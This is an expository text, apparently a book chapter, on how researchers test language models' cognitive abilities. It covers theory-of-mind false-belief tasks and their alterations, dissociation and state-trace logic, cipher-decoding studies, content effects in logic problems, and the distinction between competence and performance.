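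In 1998 the psychologist Cecilia Heyes proposed a test of whether chimpanzees work out what others see or only follow rules about others' behavior. A chimpanzee first tries on two pairs of goggles with rims of different colors, and can see through only one pair. It then meets people wearing the goggles. The chimpanzee has never watched anyone else act in either pair, so a rule about others' behavior gives it no reason to treat the wearers differently. It would have a reason if it could use its own experience with the goggles to work out what each wearer sees.

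A 2019 experiment by Fumihiro Kano and colleagues used a barrier instead of goggles. Apes who had found the barrier opaque looked to the old location of a moved object, as if expecting a person behind the barrier to search there, but apes who had found it see-through did not. Critics of the goggles test can still reply that an animal might learn that nobody, including itself, finds things from behind such an obstacle. A written version for a language model would need an invented material whose properties appear only in the prompt, because the training text contains many descriptions of people looking through glass.

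### Kosinski's forty tasks

Kosinski (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested language models on 40 false-belief tasks, half following the Sally–Anne pattern and half about containers with misleading labels. In one of the label stories, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and reads the label without looking inside. The model must complete a sentence in which Sam phones a friend to say that she has found a bag full of something. A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote the original stories in August 2021, and the models' training data dated from before September 2021, so the models are unlikely to have recalled these particular stories.

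The first version of the study, from February 2023, included only stories in which the character is wrong. A model could therefore pass by always naming the label. After criticism, Kosinski added three controls to each task in which the character's belief is true:

| Version of the popcorn story | What Sam should believe | "Name the label" | "Assume Sam is wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed bag labeled "chocolate" | Chocolate | Chocolate | Chocolate |
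| Sam looks inside before reading the label | Popcorn | Chocolate | Chocolate |
| The label is correct | Popcorn | Popcorn | Chocolate |
| A cousin tells Sam the truth and she believes it | Popcorn | Chocolate | Chocolate |

Each version has a copy with popcorn and chocolate swapped, and each of the eight stories has one question about the real contents and one about the belief. A model solved a task only if it answered all 16 questions correctly. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, the two best earlier models solved 20%, and the oldest models solved none.

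This scoring makes guessing very unlikely to succeed, but it also magnifies differences between models. If errors were independent, a model that answered 98% of the questions correctly would solve about 72% of the tasks, and one that answered 90% correctly would solve about 19%. Kosinski compares GPT-4's score with six-year-olds' performance, but the children's results come from past studies rather than these 40 tasks.

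The controls exclude both rules in the table for any task that GPT-4 solved, but they don't exclude a slightly longer rule, "name the label unless the text mentions that Sam looked inside or that someone told her". To test for this rule, an experimenter needs a story in which Sam can find out what is in the bag but the text mentions neither. *Do large language models have a theory of mind?* (Pang, Pang and colleagues, 2025), a reply to Kosinski, recommends continuing as animal researchers do, with many experiments that each exclude another alternative explanation, such as learned associations.

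### Ullman's eight alterations

Some suitable stories already existed. In the same month as Kosinski's first version, Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, took the popcorn story and a story about a cat and altered each in four ways. In the original cat story, John puts the cat in a basket and goes to school, and Mark moves it to a box while he is away. GPT-3.5 passed both originals. On the altered versions, it gave these probabilities to the answer that would have been right before the change:

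| Alteration | Old answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 98% |
| A friend she trusts has told her about the popcorn | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 87% |
| Both containers are transparent | John thinks the cat is in the first one | 94% |
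| The cat is *on* the containers, and John looks around the room | John thinks the cat is on the first one | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | John thinks the cat is in the first one | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Mark thinks the cat is in the first one | 99% |

Most of these errors are hard to excuse, especially the last. The story in which Sam can't read is a weaker test, because she can't see into the bag either, so she has no way of knowing that it holds popcorn.

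The wording of the prompt also mattered. With the transparent bag, GPT-3.5 leaned toward popcorn (58%) when the sentence to complete was about what Sam loves eating. Ullman at first reported the opposite, then traced the difference to an accidental double space in the prompt. Eight prompts based on two stories show that GPT-3.5 could fail badly, but not how often it would.

In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) applied the alterations to Kosinski's whole set, producing 183 test examples. In the stories about moved objects, GPT-4 got 97.5% of the originals right. Its score fell to 83.3% when someone had told the character about the move, and to 68.8% when the question was about the person who had moved the object. It got none right when the containers were transparent or when "on" replaced "in".

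An older model, davinci-002, had scored 66.7% with transparent containers and 71.4% with "on". Newer models had become worse at these alterations while becoming better at the standard story, as we would expect if they had learned the standard story's answer more firmly. But the samples are small. The 73 examples with moved objects cover five versions, or about 15 each. Even if the items were independent, a model that failed all 15 could still have a true pass rate of up to about 18%, and stories that share a template are not really independent.

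Shapira and colleagues suggest that such a habit might arise because people seldom write down the obvious, so few stories describe someone seeing an object and then knowing where it is. Posttraining may also lead models to treat every detail in a prompt as relevant, including a label that no longer matters.

### Which step fails?

Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tried to find the step at which GPT-4 goes wrong on the transparent-container story. In their example, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labeled "jam", reads the label and is delighted. GPT-4 has to choose whether she loves eating ice cream or jam. They spelled out one inference at a time and ran each version 20 times on each of 14 stories.

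| Change to the story | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|
| None (the container is "transparent") | 20% |
| "See-through" instead of "transparent" | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 20% |
| After reading the label, she looks at the container | 40% |
| She looks and recognizes what the label says | 27% |
| She looks and visualizes what is inside | 56% |
| She looks and recognizes what is inside | 90% |

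Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 mainly failed to infer that a person who looks at a transparent container recognizes what it holds. Comparing a sentence about recognizing the label with one about recognizing the contents is a good control, because the two sentences are almost the same length and both add text between the label and the question.

But the sentence that worked best also comes close to giving the answer away. A model following the longer rule that survived Kosinski's controls would pass too, if the rule let any explicit mention of Anna finding out override the label. Such a rule is less shallow than "name the label", but it still depends on the text to report what the character perceives, which someone who understands perception can usually work out without being told.

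### New stories for reasoning models

Ullman's stories have been online with their answers since 2023, so a newer model may pass them because they were in its training data. Hu and colleagues also warn of "training away", in which a company keeps updating a model on items the model failed. They compare this to a multiplication program that adds each missed problem to a lookup table, so its scores rise even though it never learns to multiply.

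For this reason de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new stories based on Ullman's principles, one for each alteration. They gave the stories to four reasoning models available in 2025 (GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, Grok-3-mini and Claude) and to Claude with its reasoning switched off. Each story had two scores, and an answer with its explanation could earn no, half or full credit.

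The reasoning models got full credit for 34 of 40 answers on five of the seven alterations with published scores. They could handle a see-through shoe box, a character who had written the misleading label himself, and a phone call about a moved flower. Claude without reasoning got full credit for only 4 of 10 answers on the same five. The other two alterations changed stories about a moved object, one by making the containers transparent and the other by replacing "in" with "on". On these two, the reasoning models scored zero on 14 of 16 answers, and GPT-5 got half credit for the remaining two answers.

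In the "on" story, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school. Lin moves it onto a suitcase and leaves for a swimming class. Adu comes back and enters the room, and the story ends with a statement that he doesn't know what happened there while he was away. The model has to complete two sentences, one about where Adu will look for the flower and one about where he thinks it is.

De Haan and colleagues expect "the suitcase" both times. At school, Adu believes that the flower is on the chest. Once he is in the room, he should see it on the suitcase, since nothing hides it, and change his mind. Claude answered that he would look on the chest. In its reasoning summary, a condensed version of the steps it wrote before answering, Claude called the story a "classic false belief task". The summary lists the events in order but ends with Adu's return from school. It leaves out that he enters the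 room, which is what makes this story different.

### Template, picture or ambiguity

One explanation is that the familiar form of the story triggers a template, and the model fills in the standard ending. Claude's phrase and the missing event both fit this, although written reasoning is an uncertain guide to what produced an answer. However, the same models passed the phone-call story, which has the same characters, the same furniture and the same sentence about what Adu doesn't know. If there is a template, the models don't follow it when the text mentions that someone told Adu about the move.

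De Haan and colleagues argue instead that these alterations are trivial only for someone who pictures the room. They say a model working from words has to derive, in several steps, that a person who walks in can see a flower lying on a suitcase. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) similarly points out that a model trained only on text has never seen a transparent bag. This explanation is compatible with the successes with the shoe box, because that story states that you can see what is inside. It fits less well with Pi and colleagues' finding that telling GPT-4 that anyone could see into the container made no difference. At least for that model and that story, the missing physical fact was not the main obstacle.

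The question may also be ambiguous. Ullman's "on" story said that John looks around the room, but the new story has no such sentence, and its questions don't specify a moment. As Adu steps through the door, he still thinks the flower is on the chest. "Look for" suggests that he hasn't seen it yet, since nobody needs to look for a flower in plain view. The last sentence also suggests this, because someone who sees the flower on the suitcase knows that it has moved. A careful reader could defend "the chest", at least for the question about where Adu will look. No people were tested on these stories, so we don't know how many would give that answer.

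A few further items would separate the explanations. In its pure form, each predicts the following answers:

| Further item | Template | Trouble picturing the room | Ambiguous question |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate question: can someone in the doorway see the flower? | Yes | No | Yes |
| The last sentence is gone, Adu looks at the chest and then at the suitcase, and the question is where he *now* thinks the flower is | Chest | Chest | Suitcase |
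| The same, with a sentence saying that the flower is in plain view | Chest | Suitcase | Suitcase |

A model could answer "suitcase" in the last two rows by naming the flower's current location. Each row therefore needs a companion story in which Lin shuts the flower inside the suitcase, out of sight. Adu should then still think the flower is on the chest, provided he can't see that it is gone. An opaque cover over the spot on the chest would prevent him from seeing this.

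Some evidence for a template comes from a larger set of stories. De Haan and colleagues reproduce scores that Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues published in 2025 for a reworded collection of Sally–Anne-style problems, some with false beliefs and some with true ones. OpenAI's o3-mini, an early reasoning model, can spend more or less effort on reasoning before it answers:

| Reasoning effort of o3-mini | False-belief questions correct | True-belief questions correct | Average |
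|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| Medium | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
| High | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |

At higher effort settings, o3-mini gave the false-belief answer more often, whether or not that answer was right, so it got no better at telling the two kinds of story apart. A test with only false-belief stories would have shown an improvement from 62.5% to 99.5%. The related model o1 did not get worse on true-belief questions with more effort, but at every setting it answered fewer than half of them correctly, compared with at least 96% of the false-belief questions.

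Claude's results on the new stories support the conclusion in the title of de Haan and colleagues' paper, that reasoning makes models more robust, but o3-mini's results suggest that reasoning can strengthen a habit.

### How much one failure should count

Ullman argues that failures on altered items should outweigh a high average. Suppose a machine answers 100 questions like 5 × 5 correctly and then gets 213 × 261 completely wrong. Its score is above 99%, but the one failure suggests that it memorized the small products rather than learning to multiply. A single counterexample can refute the claim that an ability is general, but passing an item rules out only the shortcuts that would have failed it. Ullman expected later models to pass his altered items and argued that this would not settle whether they have a theory of mind. Researchers could still trust the tests for children, who encounter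 far less text than a language model does and whose minds we have other reasons to think work differently.

The argument is sound as long as the failure comes from lacking the ability, but many people who can multiply would get 213 × 261 wrong in their heads. Shapira and colleagues go further than Ullman and write that a model that fails even one theory-of-mind task doesn't have theory of mind in general, a standard that many people would also fail. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024) compared models with 1,907 people, and Hu and colleagues cite it as evidence that people also do worse on altered stories, though not as badly as the models.

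Altering an item to remove a shortcut can also damage the item. Mitchell's essay recounts a long dispute of this kind about infants. In a 2007 experiment, infants watched one puppet help a climber up a hill and another push it down, and nearly all of them then reached for the helper. A second team noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill only in the helping scene. When they moved the bounce to the other scene, the infants preferred the puppet that pushed the climber down. The original study's first author replied that the new scenes had made it harder to see what the climber was trying to do. In 2024, a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

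Stories written to test language models can have similar flaws. Hu and colleagues point to a story by Shapira's team about a mislabeled hard drive, whose label "confusingly" names video files. The word leads readers to expect a confused character, so they may still expect her to be wrong about the drive's contents even after her boss tells her what is on it.

Testing people on the same stories helps show how much a model's failure should count. Suppose a shortcut always gives the answer "the chest". If only 5% of people give that answer, and we take this as the error rate of a system that tracks beliefs, then the same answer from a model favors the shortcut by a factor of 20. If half of people give it, the factor is only 2. People's error rates are an imperfect substitute for that system's, because a model that tracked beliefs might make different errors. But they are still better than the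 experimenter's own sense of what is trivial, which is all de Haan and colleagues had.

### Matching answers or matching computations

Hu and colleagues distinguish the claim that a model's answers match people's from the claim that its computations do. How to use people's answers on altered stories also depends on which claim is being tested. Most of the favorable evidence, including Kosinski's, concerns the answers, while Ullman and Shapira's team altered the stories to learn about the computation. The results don't contradict each other, because a model can do as well as six-year-olds on 40 tasks by a method that fails when the container is transparent.

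The target for an altered story depends on which of the two claims is being tested. If 30% of people say that Adu thinks the flower is on the chest, a model that always says "the suitcase" scores higher than they do but doesn't match their behavior. For a claim about computation, the overall score matters less than which alterations the model fails on. If a model failed only on transparent containers, while people found all the alterations about equally easy, it would probably be reaching its answers differently from people.

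Hu and colleagues recommend starting from a theory of the computation instead of collecting more trick stories. One such theory is that people work backward from actions to beliefs and desires. It predicts how an answer should change when a story changes what the character sees, wants or believes, so an experimenter can vary one of these at a time. An experimenter can also let a model learn from scenes in which a figure crosses a bridge to save effort, then test it on scenes in which the figure goes through a hole in a wall.

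Ullman declined to publish a systematic generator of altered stories because someone could train a model on its output, and the model could then pass without anyone learning what it had picked up. Hu and colleagues' answer to this problem is to test models whose weights are public and fixed. An experimenter can write a new alteration after the weights are released and be sure that nobody has trained that copy of the model on it, although older stories of the same kind may still be in its training data.

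## What dissociations between tasks can show

Researchers can also learn about a mechanism by comparing performance on whole tasks instead of altering single stories. They look for a dissociation, in which a factor affects performance on one task but has little or no effect on another. The method comes from the study of people with brain injuries. In 1953, a surgeon treated the epilepsy of a man known as H.M. by removing parts of both his temporal lobes. Afterward, H.M. could still repeat back a short list of digits, but he could no longer form lasting memories of new events. In the late 1960s, Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice described a patient, K.F., with roughly the reverse pattern. He could hold only one or two digits in mind but learned new material normally.

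The scores below are invented, but they follow the same patterns:

| | Repeating digits at once | Recalling a word list the next day |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy adult | 95% | 80% |
| Patient A, like H.M. | 93% | 5% |
| Patient B, like K.F. | 30% | 78% |

Patient A alone shows a single dissociation, and the two patients together show a double dissociation. In *Double Dissociation*, Davies traces the term to the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber, who warned in 1955 that a single dissociation may mean only that one task is more vulnerable to damage. For example, Karl Lashley had found that rats could still run a simple maze after losing up to half of their cortex, but that losing more than 15% seriously disturbed their running of a complex one. We can explain this without supposing that rats have separate mechanisms for simple and complex mazes. Similarly, patient A might have lost some general capacity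 that is needed more for recalling words than for repeating digits. Patient B is evidence against this, because someone with too little of that capacity to repeat digits should do even worse at recalling words.

Teuber thought that conclusive proof required a double dissociation. Davies argues that a double dissociation supports separate mechanisms only as evidence usually supports a theory, when that theory explains it better than its rivals do. Shallice pointed out in 1988 that although separate modules would produce double dissociations, it is a fallacy to conclude from this that finding double dissociations shows the modules exist. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* tests the inference by systematically damaging the parts of a simple electrical system, and argues that double dissociations typically don't reveal how such a system divides into modules.

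Language models can produce a double dissociation that looks as clear as the one between the two patients. On the reworded Sally–Anne problems that de Haan and colleagues discuss, GPT-4o answered 38.5% of false-belief questions and 80.5% of true-belief questions correctly. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview scored 100% and 36%. These scores could come from a single tendency to answer that the character is mistaken, weak in GPT-4o and strong in o1-preview. A stronger tendency would raise the false-belief score and lower the true-belief score, so the results don't require separate mechanisms for the two kinds of belief.

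### Plotting one task against the other

John Dunn and Kim Kirsner proposed a stricter test in 1988, and Kadlec and van Rooij explain its logic in *Beyond Existence*. Suppose one internal quantity determines the scores on both tasks, and each score only ever rises or only ever falls as that quantity increases. If both scores rise with it, no change of conditions can improve one and worsen the other. If one rises and the other falls, as with the tendency to call characters mistaken, the two scores can never improve together. A single quantity therefore can't make the scores improve together under one change of conditions and move in opposite directions under another. Dunn and Kirsner called this combination a reversed association.

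On the belief questions, the two scores moved in opposite directions between GPT-4o and o1-preview, but both were higher for o1 at high effort (97% and 49%) than for o3-mini at medium effort (90.5% and 38.5%). This suggests that the models also differ in how well they tell the two kinds of story apart. The scores come in half-point steps, which suggests about 200 questions of each kind. If so, the rise from 38.5% to 49% is only about twice its standard error and could be partly luck.

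State-trace analysis extends this test to many conditions. Suppose an experimenter asks a model what the characters in a story believe and what happened in the story. The questions about what happened require only memory. The stories come in three lengths, and the model answers with or without written reasoning. Each condition becomes a point on a graph, with the memory score on the horizontal axis and the belief score on the vertical axis. The experimenter then checks whether a single curve that never falls can pass through all the points, allowing for measurement error.

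Here are two invented outcomes. Each cell gives the percentage correct on memory questions, then on belief questions.

| Story length | Without reasoning | With reasoning, outcome 1 | With reasoning, outcome 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 60, 20 | 80, 43 | 62, 55 |
| Medium | 75, 35 | 90, 66 | 76, 72 |
| Short | 88, 60 | 96, 85 | 89, 90 |

In outcome 1, memory scores of 60, 75, 80, 88, 90 and 96 go with belief scores of 20, 35, 43, 60, 66 and 85, so a single rising curve fits. An experimenter who used only short stories would have found that reasoning added 8 points to memory and 25 to belief, and might have reported a dissociation. Belief gains more because the curve is steep where memory scores approach 100%. According to *Evidence for a multidimensional account of cognitive and affective theory of mind*, many key dissociations in human psychology have disappeared in this way under state-trace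 analysis.

In outcome 2, the model scores 62 on memory and 55 on belief for long stories with reasoning, and 75 on memory and 35 on belief for medium stories without it. Because memory is better in the second condition and belief is worse, no rising curve can pass through both points. *In Search of the Factors Behind Naive Sentence Judgments* calls this "breaking the line" and lists several statistical tests for it. These tests matter here because, with 100 questions per score, the 13-point difference in memory would be only about two standard errors.

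*State-trace analysis meets personality measurement* gives two possible reasons why the line might really break. Either at least two internal quantities affect the scores, or it was wrong to assume that each score always moves in one direction as a single quantity increases. Two quantities need not be two reasoning mechanisms, since one could be the ability to track beliefs and the other a preference for answering "yes".

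The quantities also need not vary independently. Kadlec and van Rooij show this with a counterexample to a claim by Dunn and Kirsner. Let the score on one task be *p*₁ + *p*₂, the sum of the efficiencies of two processes, and let *p*₂ always equal −*p*₁². If *p*₁ rises from 0.2 to 0.5 to 0.8, that score rises from 0.16 to 0.25 and then falls back to 0.16, while the score on a second task that depends only on *p*₁ keeps improving. This is a reversed association, even though *p*₁ completely determines *p*₂.

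A single curve doesn't prove that there is only one process either. *Multiple latent variables but functionally dependent output mappings* describes how several processes can produce one curve, for instance if every condition in the experiment changes them together. Longer stories might make it harder both to remember events and to track beliefs, so an experimenter who varied only length could not separate the two.

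### What takes the place of the injury

Davies lists assumptions that let researchers draw conclusions about healthy minds from injured ones, including that healthy people's minds have the same basic components and that an injury can damage or remove components but can't add new ones. A behavioral study of a language model involves no injury, so the experimenter has to vary something else.

Changing only the items gives the cleanest comparison, because the weights and instructions stay the same. Changing the prompt also keeps the weights fixed, but it can give the model a new method, as when asking it to predict an opponent's move turned a game into a two-step procedure. Raising the reasoning effort has the same problem, because the model might either use one method more carefully or switch to another.

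Comparing different models is the closest parallel to comparing patients, but it is much less safe to assume that the models share the same components. H.M. and K.F. presumably had similar memory systems before their injuries, whereas two models may differ in size, training text and posttraining. There is also no healthy version of either model to compare it with.

### A cipher with probable and improbable answers

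McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, kept the task fixed and varied the items. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to decode messages in rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that *stay* becomes *fgnl*. Moving each letter back 13 places works equally well whatever the message says. But they predicted that a model trained to predict text would do better when the answer was probable text. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an answer given the coded message is proportional to

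Pr(coded message | answer) × Pr(answer).

If a model knew the cipher perfectly, the first term would be zero for every answer except the right one, so the second term would make no difference. A model that is slightly unsure of the cipher still has several possible answers, and the second term favors the more probable ones.

The test materials started with 100 probable sentences from an online news service, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" Another language model replaced some of the words with unlikely ones of the same length, which gave "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" Shuffling the middle of that sentence gave the least probable version, "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" Since the last two versions contain the same words, any difference between them must come from word order.

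GPT-4 decoded 51% of the probable sentences correctly and 13% of the least probable ones. Its errors could be quite fluent. Given "Well, if they don't come, so be it" in a rarer cipher that shifts each letter two places, it answered "Well, if there isn't cake, to be it".

This result avoids the usual problem with single dissociations, which is that one task may simply be harder than the other. Decoding letter by letter is no harder for an improbable sentence than for a probable one of the same length, so GPT-4 would have done equally well on both if it had used only that method. It must have relied at least partly on which words were likely. McCoy and colleagues claim only that some items are harder than others for these models, not that the models can't do them.

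Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, separated several influences within the same task. They had GPT-4 decode seven-letter strings encoded with each of the 25 possible alphabet shifts, writing out the decoding one letter at a time.

| Possible influence | Predicted pattern | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Working through the alphabet with occasional slips | Lower when there are more places to move | Fell as shifts grew, then rose again from 20 to 25 |
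| Familiarity with a particular cipher | Higher at 13, the most common shift in online text | Jumped at 13 |
| Probability of the answer | Higher for common words than for nonsense strings | 70% at best and 26% at worst |

The rise in accuracy after 20 fits step-by-step work, because one can undo a shift of 25 by moving forward one place. The jump at 13 is the most informative result, because a model that only worked through the alphabet should have done worst there. Even by the shorter route, a shift of 13 takes the most steps to undo. Prabhakar and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 combined memorization with a noisy form of reasoning.

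They also gave GPT-4 an equivalent task with numbers in place of letters, and it scored nearly 100%. They conclude that GPT-4 can do the reasoning the cipher requires, and that it was doing something other than purely following rules when it worked with letters. But the letter version also requires knowing each letter's position in the alphabet, which could explain part of the gap.

Reasoning models reduced the effect of probability but did not remove it. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, found that o1-preview's accuracy at decoding ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. *CipherBank* (2025) reports that all the models it examined, including the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, made many errors on names in two of its ciphers. One would expect these errors if the models partly guess from context, since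 context seldom determines a name.

In initial tests, o1-preview scored close to 100% on both common and rare versions of a task, such as sorting words into alphabetical or reverse alphabetical order, which left little room for a difference. When all the words began with *i*, so that the first letter no longer helped, it did substantially better at alphabetical order than at reverse order. Tasks with nearly equal accuracy could also differ in how many tokens the model used before answering. It formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%, but used far more tokens for the second letters. Today's reasoning models are much stronger than o1-preview, so a new study would probably need harder ciphers and would have to record token counts as well as answers.

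### Logic problems that people also get wrong

Some influences that strict reasoning would ignore affect people as well as language models. For example, many people accept that if all students read and some people who read also write essays, then some students write essays. They are much less likely to accept that if all students read and some people who read are professors, then some students are professors. Both arguments have the same form, and both are invalid. Psychologists call this influence of subject matter on reasoning a content effect.

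Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, tested several models on three kinds of logic problem. They wrote new items to avoid contamination and gave the same items to people. On simple inferences about size, content had no detectable effect on the accuracy of people or models. On arguments like those about students, both tended to call an argument valid when its conclusion was believable.

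Validity also affected the answers. People and most of the models were more sensitive to whether a conclusion followed when it was unbelievable. A model that judged only believability would have treated valid and invalid arguments alike, so crossing validity with believability rules out that heuristic as the full explanation.

The third problem was the Wason selection task. People see four cards showing *D*, *F*, *3* and *7*, and must choose which to turn over to check the rule "if a card has a *D* on one side, it has a *3* on the other". The right choices are *D* and *7*, but many people choose *3* instead of *7*. They do much better when the rule is that people drinking alcohol must be at least 21. Realistic rules also clearly helped three of the five models, but the evidence for the other two was weaker.

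People also show content effects, so a content effect in a model is poor evidence that the model doesn't reason, unless we conclude the same about people. The shared effect is also only modest evidence that people and models share a mechanism. Lampinen and colleagues found that people and models tended to have trouble with the same individual arguments, even after allowing for validity and believability. That similarity is more specific than a shared average effect, but some arguments may confuse any system that learned from ordinary language. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) describes the behavioral evidence as robust and the mechanism as poorly understood, and looks for the mechanism in the models' internal representations.

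Newer models appear to show less of this bias. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, compared models' accuracy on arguments where logic and belief agree and arguments where they conflict. Twelve of the 14 models were more accurate when logic and belief agreed. The gap was as large as 46.9 percentage points for weak models and below 2 for the best.

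But this measure doesn't distinguish belief from a habit of rejecting arguments. Half of the 160 arguments use invented words such as "blargs", and the study groups their conclusions with the unbelievable ones. Going by the study's totals, a model that always answered "incorrect" would be right on 64 of the 82 arguments where logic and belief agree and 20 of the 78 where they conflict, a gap of 52 percentage points. Leaving out the arguments with invented words and measuring how often each model answers "incorrect" would show how much of each model's gap comes from belief.

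### Belief questions and memory questions

De Haan and colleagues used a control much like the one in the worked example. They gave models stories about several characters, then asked whether statements about the characters' thoughts and about the facts of the story were true. If a model fails the questions about thoughts but answers the questions about facts correctly, poor recall of the story is a less likely explanation for its errors.

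The models made slightly more than twice as many errors on the questions about thoughts. De Haan and colleagues drew no conclusion from this, because the models missed the same questions, which may simply have been hard. The scores support their caution. All the errors about thoughts came at the third level of nesting, as in "Ann thinks that Ben wants Carla to believe something". Every model answered the fourth- and fifth-level questions correctly, so the depth of nesting apparently did not cause the errors.

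With so few hard questions, one badly worded statement could produce the whole difference. A better control would pair each question about thoughts with a memory question of similar length that people find equally hard. It would also need many pairs, since testing more models on the same few questions can't show whether the topic is difficult or only those questions are.

### Comparing tasks across 54 models

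With enough models, researchers can also study which abilities tend to occur together. If two tasks draw on the same ability, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the other. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 open-weight models text versions of 13 psychological tasks and compared the results with published human data.

The main pattern was that some models did better than others on most tasks. One dimension accounted for 39% of the variation in scores and correlated at 0.80 with the logarithm of the number of parameters. A correlation between two tasks may therefore reflect model size, much as two unrelated abilities might both be worse in patients with larger injuries.

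Hou and colleagues then tested whether tasks from the same area of psychology, such as working memory, had anything more in common. They predicted each task's scores for model families left out of the analysis. Adding scores from related tasks reduced the prediction error by 3%, but about 15% of all possible ways to sort the tasks into groups of the same sizes did at least as well. The test usually detected simulated groupings about as strong as those in human data, so a lack of sensitivity alone does not explain the result. However, the result covers only these 13 text versions of the tasks, and a task that measures working memory in people may test something else in a model that has the whole list in its input.

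Similar effects in people and models also hid different errors. In one task, participants see a series of letters and say whether the current letter matches the one two places back. Both people and models reported more false matches for lures, letters that had appeared recently but not two places back, than for other nonmatching letters. But models reported matches for 33% of those other letters, compared with 7% for people.

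The 54 models belong to 23 families, and versions within a family often share training data and methods, so the models are not independent cases. Hou and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole families when calculating uncertainty. Families from different companies may also have learned from many of the same web pages, or from text that other models wrote. A behavior that appears in all of them could have a single source in that text, in which case the families would not be independent evidence either.

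If *n* results each have a correlation of *r* with every other, their average is only as precise as the average of *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent results. With 23 model families and a correlation of 0.3, that is about three independent results, and adding more families could never raise it above 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3. Nobody knows the true correlation, and it will differ from task to task, but counting how many models show an effect overstates the evidence. Varying the test items given to a single model avoids this problem, though the result then applies only to that model.

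### Naming pictures with a damaged model

Some researchers have gone back to the original method and damaged the model. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients* (Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026) compared 88 people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, with LLaVA, a model that takes pictures as well as text. Both named the same 175 pictures. The researchers compared their answers, but the study was not purely behavioral because they damaged LLaVA by adding random noise to its weights.

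They reasoned that LLaVA chooses among words by meaning but has no stage that assembles speech sounds. They therefore expected its meaning-based errors, such as "dog" for a cat, to occur on the same pictures as patients' errors of that kind, but did not expect this for errors that depend on sound, such as "mat" for a cat. The correlations across pictures were between 0.32 and 0.50 for six of the eight response types, including correct answers, but only 0.11 for words that sounded like the target and 0.08 for invented words unlike the target.

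The pattern fits the prediction, but the division is less sharp than it looks. The researchers made no firm prediction for two of the six response types that matched. The uncertainty intervals for meaning-based errors and similar-sounding words overlap, and the correlation for similar-sounding words reached 0.27 when the researchers damaged only one particular layer of the network. Some of the matches may also come from general difficulty, because a picture that is hard to recognize can produce several kinds of error in both patients and models. When failures to respond are excluded, the model's most common type of error on a picture never matched the patients'.

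Yang and colleagues suggest testing this more directly by giving such a model a component trained on speech sounds. If the missing sound stage explains the result, the model's similar-sounding errors should then start to occur on the same pictures as patients' do.

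## Telling a missing ability from a failed performance

A person with aphasia may fail to name a picture of a cat and still know what a cat is. Cognitive scientists describe such cases by distinguishing competence, which is what a system can do under ideal conditions given its internal capacities, from performance, which is how well it does on a particular test under particular conditions. The linguist Noam Chomsky drew the distinction in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965). For him, competence was a speaker's knowledge of a language, and performance was the use of that knowledge in real situations, where distraction and limited memory interfere.

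Sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses show why linguists wanted the distinction. "The letter that the clerk who the manager scolded typed was missing a page" is grammatical, though most people have to read it twice. "The letter that the clerk who the manager scolded was missing a page" is ungrammatical because "the clerk" has no verb, but many readers don't notice. If linguists treated these reactions as direct evidence of what people know, they would conclude that English allows the second sentence and forbids the first. The usual explanation is that people know the rule but lose track of which nouns still need verbs.

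In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) applied the distinction to machine learning. Systems that match people's accuracy also make strange mistakes, and he asked when such mistakes reflect a real difference in capacity. He advised putting people and machines under the same constraints before comparing them. For example, an image classifier that must choose a label from a fixed list can't answer that a patch of static looks a little like a baseball but isn't one. When people have to choose from the same list, they pick the classifier's label more often than chance.

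Not everyone accepts that language models have a competence separate from their performance. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, discuss the linguist Roni Katzir's view that a model's behavior directly reflects its competence. As they read him, a model computes the same probabilities whenever it receives the same text, so extra time would not help it. That was reasonable for models that answered at once, but reasoning models do benefit from extra time, as GPT-5.4 did on letter strings.

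### Competence without "knowledge"

One could object that only people have knowledge, so applying Chomsky's definition of competence to a model assumes what is in dispute. Millière and Rathkopf (2026) avoid the word "knowledge" in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*. They define performance as how well a system's behavior meets some standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under fair testing conditions.

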